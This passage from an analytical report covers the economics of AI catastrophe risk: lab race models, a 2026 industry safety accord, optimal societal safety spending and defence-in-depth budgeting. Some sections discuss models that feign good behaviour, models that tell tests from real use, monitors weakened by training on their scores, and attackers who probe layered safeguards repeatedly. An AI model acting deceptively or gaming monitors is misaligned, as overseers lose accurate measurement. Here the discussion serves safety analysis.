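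Some results are more robust. With a 36-month takeoff, the common rule still cuts research to almost nothing and the risk to 4 percent. In every variation Gan reports, racing labs run a much higher risk than labs under the common rule, though the exact percentages are much less reliable. Practitioners can conclude from the model that a binding limit on speed could be worth far more than one lab's restraint, provided that delay makes AI safer.

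### What the companies signed

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

Gan describes four layers in the accord's text. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they act as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set safety standards.

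The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. The companies write that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Webindia123 reported the accord under the headline *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

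The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December after a meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The list names SpaceX where the accord named xAI. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

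### What the model can say about the accord

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. It sets no limit on research, so a racing lab's cutoff stays at 8.3 percent a month. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would still leave each lab free to choose its speed. The accord could make the race safer if audits lead labs to do more safety work or to do it better. Gan estimates a risk of 53.6 percent at a 25 percent safety share, but this is an optimistic guide to the accord's effect because the accord doesn't require any particular share.

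This conclusion follows almost directly from the setup of Gan's model, in which nothing connects an audit to a lab's speed. In practice, a board committee that receives a bad audit might postpone a training run or a release. The model also assumes that labs already know the hazard exactly, so an audit gives them no new information about it. If real managers underestimate the danger, an audit could persuade them to slow down even though their incentives haven't changed. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work, and that the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Rivals and the public may therefore never learn what the auditors find.

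The regular meetings could also matter because companies that meet to set safety standards could discuss pace too, although competition law may prevent this. Gan notes that lawyers have already raised antitrust concerns about the meetings. His model cannot show whether an exemption would be harmless, but it does suggest treating agreements on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output.

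The auditors may be the most useful part of the accord for anyone who wants a common rule later. The AI Futures Project's compute minimums depend on auditors with extensive access inside the companies, who can check that compute reported as serving customers is used for that. Auditors hired under the accord could learn to do this, but only if the companies open their compute records, which none of the commitments Stan lists requires.

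## How much a whole society should spend on reducing the risk

A government that could hold every lab to a common rule would still have to decide how much safety is worth paying for. Gan's common rule does not answer this, because it counts only the labs' own payoffs. Other economists have modeled a whole society as the planner and asked how much people would give up to make their own deaths less likely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, concluded that the United States could justify spending at least 1 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) every year, even if nobody cared about future generations.

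Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes a rough calculation and then builds a model to support it. Both depend on how much safety a given sum of money would buy, which nobody knows.

### A life worth $10 million

When American agencies assess a safety rule, they value each life it would save at about $10 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that this figure comes mainly from studies of how much extra pay people demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 for an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they receive $10 million for a risk that kills one of them on average.

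Jones applies the same value to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, people could spread the payment over 20 years, at about 5 percent of GDP a year. This is the most they would pay to remove the whole risk, so they would pay less for a programme that removed only part of it.

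Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If AI is at least as dangerous, similar spending might seem reasonable. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 percent was the right amount. The $10 million figure also comes from choices about much smaller risks, and people may not value a 1 percent risk at a hundred times a 0.01 percent risk.

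### From a rough calculation to a model

In the model, one typical person stands for the whole population and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. An extinction may happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ) × βV

Here c is consumption during the period, and u(c) is the satisfaction, or utility, that it brings. The chance of extinction is δ, the value of the rest of life is V, and β reduces V because it lies in the future. Spending an amount x on safety lowers both c and δ. The best amount satisfies

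u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the utility lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this condition to give s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, which Jones thinks is plausibly at least 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1 percent and the value of life to be $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 per person a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1 percent and 180 gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

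All three factors change as spending changes, so a full solution needs formulas for utility and risk. For utility, Jones uses

u(c) = ū − 1/c

With this formula, doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to utility, but doubling it again adds only 0.25. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones gets this formula from a broader family by setting γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, at 2.

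For the risk, he uses

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−as)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀, and spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. The parameter *a* sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is one half, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1 to 0.75 percent. Over a ten-year period, this implies that *a* is 6.93.

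A typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left to live, but only 30 once the ten years have passed. After Jones allows for this and for discounting at 1 percent a year, the value of life falls from 180 to about 122 years of consumption. The optimal share then satisfies

e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122. At zero spending, the right side is larger than the left, so the first dollar is worth spending. The two sides are equal when s is 15.8 percent.

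### Which inputs move the answer

The table gives Jones's results for several changes to the baseline, each made separately. The last three rows are cases he mentions in which the best amount to spend is zero.

| Scenario | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year | Risk after spending |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% without spending | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% without spending | 23.2 | 1.20% |
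| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |
| Risk of 0.1% without spending | 0 | 0.1% |
| Money can remove only 10% of the risk | 0 | 1% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 10% of the removable risk | 0 | 1% |

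Halving either the risk or the value of life roughly halves optimal spending. Concern for future people raises it more than any other change in the table, although Jones adds only one generation, equal in size to the present one. He assumes each of its members has twice as much life to lose as an average person today, which triples the total value at stake.

A society should spend the most when safety work is moderately effective. It should spend less if the work achieves very little, but also if it achieves a great deal, because a smaller budget then removes most of the removable risk. The optimal amount falls quickly to zero as effectiveness declines. With the other inputs at their baseline values, a society should spend nothing if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15 percent of the removable risk.

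To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but this average combines runs in which the optimum was huge with runs in which it was zero. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

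### Ten years of safety for one year's cost

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the rough calculation. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch in time units. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he calculates the cost. He then compares that cost with a value of life expressed in years of consumption. Counting all ten years of cost divides the 4.23 in his equation by ten. The right side then starts at 0.42, below the left side's 1, so even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

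The table applies this correction and leaves the other baseline inputs unchanged.

| Risk without spending | Optimum from Jones's equation | Optimum if all ten years of cost count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. If people also value one future generation, the threshold falls to 0.8 percent, and optimal spending at a 1 percent risk is 2.7 percent of GDP. Including the full cost would raise the share of Jones's random runs in which optimal spending is zero from one in three to about four in five.

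The case for large spending holds for anyone who accepts the median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. It also holds, on a smaller scale, for people who give some weight to their descendants. It does not hold for Jones's baseline, a purely selfish society facing a 1 percent risk.

The same correction lowers the rough formula's answer from 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or about $54 billion. The answer stays above zero because the rough formula assumes that a 1 percent increase in spending always lowers the risk by the same proportion. Since 1 percent of a small budget is very little money, the first dollars must be extremely effective. In the full model, they are only slightly more effective than the dollars that follow. Neither assumption is based on data, but anyone deciding whether to fund a first serious programme would need to know which is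 closer to the truth.

### What the money would buy

In slides from August 2025, Jones followed the rough calculation with a caveat: "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" He had also softened his conclusion about spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP, from "likely optimal" in January 2025 to "could be optimal" by March.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks beside the effectiveness figure of 0.01 in his slides on the paper, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari 2025). He called the paper "admirably bold" and thought that economists should not abandon important problems for lack of data. But he noted that the deaths in the pandemic and the costs of preventing them were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of.

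He also doubted that a society can choose its safety spending separately from its AI development. Most of the safety measures that researchers propose would affect development too. A rule that delays an AI model until it passes a test may cost little money, but people lose the model's benefits in the meantime. Jones's model leaves out that loss, because income grows at the same rate whatever people spend on safety. Lashkari put all US investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP, so Jones's baseline would have the country spend sixteen times as much on safety as on AI.

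Lashkari suggested that a planner who does not trust any single probability might choose the policy with the best worst case. This rule makes spending look attractive if the planner is unsure only about the danger, since the worst case is then a high risk. It may not favour more spending if the planner is also unsure whether safety work achieves anything, because the worst case is then that the money is wasted.

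*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), presented Jones's result to a wider audience without these doubts. It summarised his conclusion as 1 to 8 percent of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. The post divided these amounts by an estimate of global AI safety spending in 2024, just over $100 million, and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more.

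The upper figure is a miscalculation, since 8 percent of US GDP is more than $2 trillion. More seriously, the two sides of the comparison measure different things. Jones's spending covers anything that lowers the risk, and he lists slowing AI down as one possibility. The $100 million is estimated spending on one field. Even if the first number were right, it would not follow that the field could use a thousand times more money well.

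One commenter objected that Jones values a life at $10 million, while charities in poor countries save one for about $5,000. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who use the official value of life and count only their own citizens. Governments do assess safety rules in roughly this way, but they would still want a list of projects with the cost and expected benefit of each.

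Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a catastrophe as killing at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. That saves about 181,500 American lives on average. Valued at a cautious $7 million each and discounted at 7 percent a year for a decade, those lives are worth $646 billion. About 80 percent of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

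AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, or $1 billion a year. Jones thinks the country can justify spending 1% of GDP, or about $300 billion a year. At Shulman and Thornley's valuation, the AI part is worth its cost if it has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. This claim is much easier to defend than Jones's because it concerns a modest budget for identifiable kinds of work.

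The 0.1-point figure is still a judgment, however. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They expect more than twenty times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones does in his baseline. That difference alone can decide whether a programme passes a cost-benefit test. A finance ministry can show the gap between such estimates by calculating how much risk reduction would justify the spending. If a life is valued at $10 million, for example, spending 1 percent of GDP on safety for ten years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.085 percentage points. Officials can then ask which projects could plausibly achieve that.

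### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Jones assumes that society will develop AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he asked whether it should if AI would bring rapid growth but might kill everyone. Suppose that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. People should then keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. According to Lashkari's summary, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

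The answer depends on γ. If γ is 1, reaching a ratio of ten takes 40 years of growth, and people accept a total risk of 33 percent to get there. If γ is 2 or 3, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and Jones finds that the acceptable risk drops to 2 percent or less, because people who already live well would rather have more years to enjoy it. But if AI cured enough diseases to halve death rates, they would accept a risk of about 25 percent even with γ at 3, because AI would then also give them more years of life.

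The same reasoning suggests that a society will buy more safety as it grows richer, since each dollar it gives up matters less and the lives it protects are worth more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this to question the idea that slowing technology makes the world safer. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Their model concerns technology in general, not AI specifically.

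Their argument begins with state risk, the danger that comes from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons or the ability to engineer viruses. If a society takes 20 years to pass through a dangerous stage of technology, and each year carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the stage adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk. Passing through it twice as fast adds only about 1. If progress stops at that stage, the yearly risk continues indefinitely, and the chance of catastrophe reaches one half after about 700 years. So if state risk is the only kind of risk, faster progress can never raise the total.

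This offers little comfort unless later stages are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in the version of December 2024, let a planner decide how much potential consumption to sacrifice. Write A for the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and k for the share it actually consumes. Then

hazard = constant × Aᵅ × kᵝ

In the model, better technology raises the hazard and consuming less lowers it. Under the assumption that β is larger than α, a society that kept its consumption fixed and put all further growth into safety would become steadily safer.

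At first, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor and the future is worth less to them. The hazard rises with technology until safety becomes worth paying for, then falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have found a similar pattern in models of pollution. The hazard falls fast enough to give civilisation a chance of lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise, extra consumption stays too valuable, and even the planner's best policy eventually ends in catastrophe.

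In their example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The planner begins to sacrifice consumption for safety about 25 years from now. In the long run, consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year because the rest of the growth goes to safety, and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year. The chance of lasting survival is about 65 percent. A sudden jump of ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, so even where acceleration helps, the gain in this example is small.

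In Gan's model of how a lab allocates compute, rising wealth does not make safety more valuable relative to serving customers, because a unit of service is worth the same at every date. The danger also ends with the takeoff, so the share of compute that goes to safety rather than customers tends to fall as the takeoff proceeds. Gan notes that growth would raise the value of safety relative to consumption if a richer society cared less about each additional unit of consumption. A lab that earns the same price for each unit of service doesn't have this reason to spend more on safety as the economy grows.

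### When faster growth adds to the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit this conclusion to cases where all technologies speed up together. They say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may well be better than speeding up or slowing down everything. The conclusion therefore does not cover speeding up AI capabilities while safety research continues at its old pace.

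In another of their examples, acceleration is fatal because safety policy improves with the calendar and does not respond to technology. The hazard in year t is the level of technology, A, divided by (1 + t)². If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard stays finite and civilisation has a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, safety policy falls behind and the chance is zero. Society would be in a similar position if government institutions needed a fixed number of years to learn how to regulate a technology.

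Transition risk can also reverse the conclusion. This is the danger in the step to a new technology, which may arise when scientists run an experiment or a lab first switches on a new AI system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time each step takes. If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel, and speed has no direct effect on the total risk of the step. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles that risk, although a planner may offset some of the increase by spending more on safety.

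When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed is an intermediate one. Suppose that at today's speed, the next stage of technology brings a state risk of 1 percent and a transition risk of 4 percent, with ζ at 2. Halving the speed makes both risks 2 percent, which lowers the total from 5 percent to 4 percent, the minimum at any speed. If the state risk were only 0.01 percent, the safest speed would be one twentieth of today's. So even if the safest growth rate is positive, reaching it could require a drastic slowdown.

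Popular accounts can miss this distinction. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the latest version in the business newsletter 2PM, quotes that version's passage on transition risk but tells executives that "risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." For AI, much depends on which kind of risk is larger. If most of the danger comes from the first systems that exceed human abilities, it is mainly transition risk, and the question is whether more time would make that step safer. If many people already have access to dangerous systems, a pause leaves that danger in place.

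The growth model also assumes a planner who responds sensibly to danger. In a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Carl Shulman objected that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Wealth alone does not remove that fear, or a lab's fear of losing a race. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that if AI systems eventually run the economy, they might underestimate the dangers of growth if developers had fixed the systems' values before anyone understood those dangers. Society would then be rich enough to pay for more safety, but people might no longer be making that decision.

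## Dividing a safety budget among layers of defence

A society or lab that has decided how much to spend on safety still has to divide the money. It will usually want several safeguards, because none works every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that combines a safety-trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs and a monitor for harmful content. This approach is called defence in depth, because every safeguard, or layer, must fail before harm occurs. It is widely recommended, but according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), nobody says how much a layer is worth.

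### The multiplication rule

Suppose three layers each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, so that one layer's failure makes the others no more likely to fail, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend this to ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the techniques are independent, all ten fail in one case in ten billion. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail 10 percent of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

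A different version of the rule needs no independence. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that protect humanity: prevention, response and resilience. They write the probability that a given risk causes extinction as

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Since g and e apply only to cases in which the earlier layers have failed, the product is exact even if the failures are related. But using failure rates from tests of each layer alone assumes that the failures are independent. A lab that wants to know what a monitor adds to a filter should therefore test the monitor on the cases that the filter missed.

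### One layer or several

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing proportional reductions in the three probabilities. Cutting c from 40 to 20 percent halves the risk of extinction, and so does cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. A planner should therefore ask which probability the money can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and hard to reduce, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and surviving an impact. Where all three layers can be improved, they recommend funding all of them if the budget is large enough.

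Whether this is right depends on how failure rates respond to money. Let a layer start with failure probability p, and let spending b on it reduce that to

p × e^(−kb)

where k measures how well the money works. With two independent layers, the chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ × e^(−k₁b₁ − k₂b₂)

If k₁ is larger than k₂, moving a dollar from the second layer to the first always lowers this total, however much each has already received. The whole budget should therefore go to the layer with the largest k, whatever the layers' starting failure rates. For example, if both layers initially fail 10 percent of the time, k₁ is 0.3 and k₂ is 0.2 per million dollars, and the budget is $10 million, putting everything into the first layer lowers total failure from 1 percent to 0.05 percent, compared with 0.08 percent for an even split.

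Under this formula, every million spent removes 26 percent of the remaining failure rate. Returns still diminish in percentage points, with the first million lowering the first layer's failure rate by 2.6 points and the tenth by less than 0.2. But only the percentage removed matters when the layers' failure probabilities are multiplied.

Spreading pays if the percentage itself shrinks, as it does when a layer's failure probability is

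p × (1 + b)^(−k)

An extra dollar now lowers the failure rate by the proportion k/(1 + b), which falls as spending rises. The best division makes this proportion equal for both layers:

k₁/(1 + b₁) = k₂/(1 + b₂)

If k is 3 for the first layer and 1 for the second, a budget of 10 should be split 8 to the first and 2 to the second. This cuts total failure by a factor of 2,187, compared with 1,331 if the first layer gets everything and 1,296 for an even split. A budget of 2 or less should go entirely to the first layer, because up to that amount each extra dollar does more good there. This agrees with Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' condition that the budget must be large enough.

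Uncertainty about k is another reason to spread the budget. In the exponential formula, suppose each layer's k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, independently of the other's. Putting a budget of 10 into one layer multiplies the total failure rate by either 0.37 or 0.007, which averages 0.19. Splitting it evenly multiplies each layer's failure rate by 0.34 on average, and the total by 0.34 × 0.34, or 0.12.

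To see why, let X be the factor by which spending half the budget on one layer multiplies its failure rate. Spending everything on one layer gives the average of X², and splitting gives the square of the average of X. The first is larger by the variance of X, so splitting helps whenever two layers have the same uncertain prospects. If beliefs about k follow a gamma distribution, a common skewed curve, averaging the exponential formula over them produces the second formula.

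The gain disappears if both layers have the same unknown k, because total failure then depends only on the combined budget. For example, two monitors that rely on the same unproven idea do little to hedge against that idea being wrong.

### The 37 percent ceiling

Cybersecurity economists have used both formulas since 2002, when Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of data. In their model, v is the probability of a breach without further spending, L is the loss from a breach and z is the amount spent. With the exponential formula, the company minimises

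vL × e^(−kz) + z

The best amount to spend is z = ln(kvL)/k, which is a share ln(x)/x of the expected loss vL, where x = kvL. This share is largest at x = e (about 2.72), where it equals 1/e, or 37 percent. If x is 1 or less, security spending is too ineffective to be worthwhile. If x is 20, the company should spend only 15 percent of the expected loss, because a small budget already removes most of the risk.

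Gordon and Loeb proved the 37 percent ceiling for their two formulas and left open whether it holds generally. Kjell Hausken showed that it does not, by using other curves for the effect of spending. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), then considered threats that a company can eliminate completely for a finite sum. In that case, the best amount to spend can approach 50 percent of the expected loss, or almost 100 percent if one of the original technical conditions is relaxed. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) notes that other mathematicians have extended the ceiling to a large class of formulas.

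The ceiling holds if an extra dollar never removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Willemson's formula breaks this condition because the last dollars needed to eliminate the threat remove the largest percentages. The condition could also fail for a safety budget if a safeguard is nearly useless until it is finished.

The ceiling applies to the whole expected loss, including harm to others, so a lab that counts only its own losses will tend to spend too little. *Investing in Cybersecurity* recommends adding money in steps of $1 million as long as each step saves more than it costs, but concedes that there is no sure way to find out how productive the next step will be.

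### One fault that defeats every layer

So far the layers have failed independently. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose a common cause defeats all three layers with probability q, and that otherwise each fails independently with probability p. Then

total failure = q + (1 − q) × p³

With p at 10 percent and q at 2 percent, the total is 2.1 percent. Someone who tested each layer alone and multiplied the results would expect about 0.1 percent. The table shows what various improvements achieve.

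| Change | Total failure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10% | |
| Halve every layer's independent failure rate | 2.01% | 4% |
| Add a fourth layer of the same kind | 2.01% | 4% |
| Halve the common cause | 1.10% | 48% |
| Add a layer that fails half the time but is immune to the common cause | 1.05% | 50% |

Even if the three layers never failed independently, the total would fall by less than 5 percent. Adding a poor safeguard of a different kind reduces the total ten times as much as adding a good one of the same kind as the existing layers.

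The budget rule also changes, because the risks from the common cause and from independent failures add instead of multiplying. Absolute reductions in risk therefore matter, and money should usually go to the larger risk first. If halving the common cause costs the same as halving one layer's failure rate, all the money should go to the common cause until it has fallen from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. Even if halving the common cause costs ten times as much, the first dollar should go there.

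If the common cause were much rarer than 0.1 percent, improving the layers would be the better investment. But each additional layer lowers that threshold. With Dung and Mai's ten layers, a common cause that occurs once in a billion cases is ten times as likely as all ten failing independently.

A common cause can be a shared power supply, a shared supplier or a mistaken assumption. In 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. Sakharov (2026) reports in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the helium flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. An error like this can weaken every safeguard that engineers design around the same worst case.

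### Whether AI safeguards fail together

Layers built by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found substantial shared failure. The paper adds that the errors of different AI models become more correlated as the models become more capable. This is a problem for a lab that plans to have AI systems check each other.

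Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Two AI judges together missed nearly five times as many dangerous actions as the multiplication rule predicted. A set of fixed rules combined with one AI judge came close to the prediction. Yang also improved the fixed rules so that they missed about a fifth fewer dangerous actions on their own. This didn't help a stack with three AI judges, because the judges already caught the additional actions that the improved rules caught.

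Yang could not establish how much of the judges' overlap came from their similarity and how much from some cases being hard for any safeguard. Hard cases alone can cause a large overlap. If a fifth of cases are hard, and each of three layers misses 45 percent of those and 1.25 percent of the rest, each layer misses 10 percent overall. Even if the layers' misses are independent within each group, all three miss the same 1.8 percent of cases, which is 18 times the 0.1 percent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

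The evidence on methods of making AI systems safe in the first place is mostly expert judgment. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques with seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Examples are a sudden jump in capability and a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Three of the techniques are cheap: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. In their table, every failure mode that affects training on human ratings also affects the other two.

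More expensive approaches have fewer weaknesses in common with these. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Dung and Mai doubt that private labs will pay for such approaches while the labs fear falling behind, and suggest public funding. They also see promise in combining debate and representation engineering, which have moderate costs. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

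They call their analysis exploratory, and some of their judgments are inconsistent. They write, for instance, that iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as prone to neither. Also, two techniques that share a failure mode may not fail in the same cases, so q cannot be derived from the table.

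The advice to favour techniques with different failure modes, even less reliable ones, follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a lab has one layer that fails 10 percent of the time and can afford another. One candidate fails 5 percent of the time overall, but 40 percent of the time when the first layer has failed. The other fails 20 percent of the time, whether or not the first layer fails. Both layers fail together 4 percent of the time with the first candidate and 2 percent with the second.

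Some of the layers that differ most from the others lie outside the AI system. Bengio and colleagues' examples include controls on the materials needed for a biological attack and plans for responding to cyberattacks. A fault in a model's training would not directly disable either. But Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI risks, and report that industry-linked initiatives have committed only tens of millions of dollars to them.

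### When the threat adapts

All these percentages assume that cases arrive without regard to the safeguards. That is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of getting past every layer, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Stopping the attacker after ten attempts reduces this to 1 percent. Monitoring that leads a lab to close suspicious accounts can therefore be very valuable, even if it never blocks a first attempt. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers' success rates within ten attempts have been falling but remain relatively high.

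An attacker can also seek out hard cases. In the example with hard and easy cases, an attacker who submits only hard ones gets past all three layers 9 percent of the time instead of 1.8 percent. Yang did not test against an adaptive attacker, and warns against treating near-independence in those tests as protection from one. Safeguards can also deter attacks by making them more expensive, but Willemson notes that Gordon and Loeb's model omits this benefit.

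Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better during tests, the measured failure rate of every layer may be too low, and testing more layers in the same way will not reveal the error. A monitor may also become less reliable if developers train a model on the monitor's scores. A budget holder may therefore do better to keep some monitors out of training, even if using them there would improve the model's measured behaviour.

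Holding some money back may also be worthwhile. Dung and Mai suggest keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025), each cyberattack makes another more likely for a while, and a company can raise its spending in response. With the paper's illustrative numbers, adjusting spending this way does up to 15 percent better than the best constant rate, but less than 3 percent better for a company that starts with strong security.

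## How people and language models play the race game

The models described so far assume that labs, governments or societies work out their best choice. One group of researchers built a race model in which players imitate others instead, and has since turned it into a game for people and language models. Human players responded strongly to their rival's last move, but hardly responded to an increase in their own risk that should have changed their play greatly.

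### A race driven by imitation

In *To regulate or not*, 100 simulated players meet in pairs and race towards a goal that takes W rounds of safe work. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, which means they start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Safe work costs c per round and runs at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing extra and runs at a higher speed, s. In each round the players split a benefit b in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish takes a prize B. An always unsafe player loses everything with probability p. From time to time, a player compares its average payoff with another's and tends to copy whoever is doing better.

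Suppose the prize far outweighs the income earned along the way. Two unsafe players share it s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. A pair is therefore better off safe if

p > 1 − 1/s

Imitation sets a stricter condition. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one, s times as fast. Before allowing for risk it earns 3s times as much, so safety spreads only if

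p > 1 − 1/(3s)

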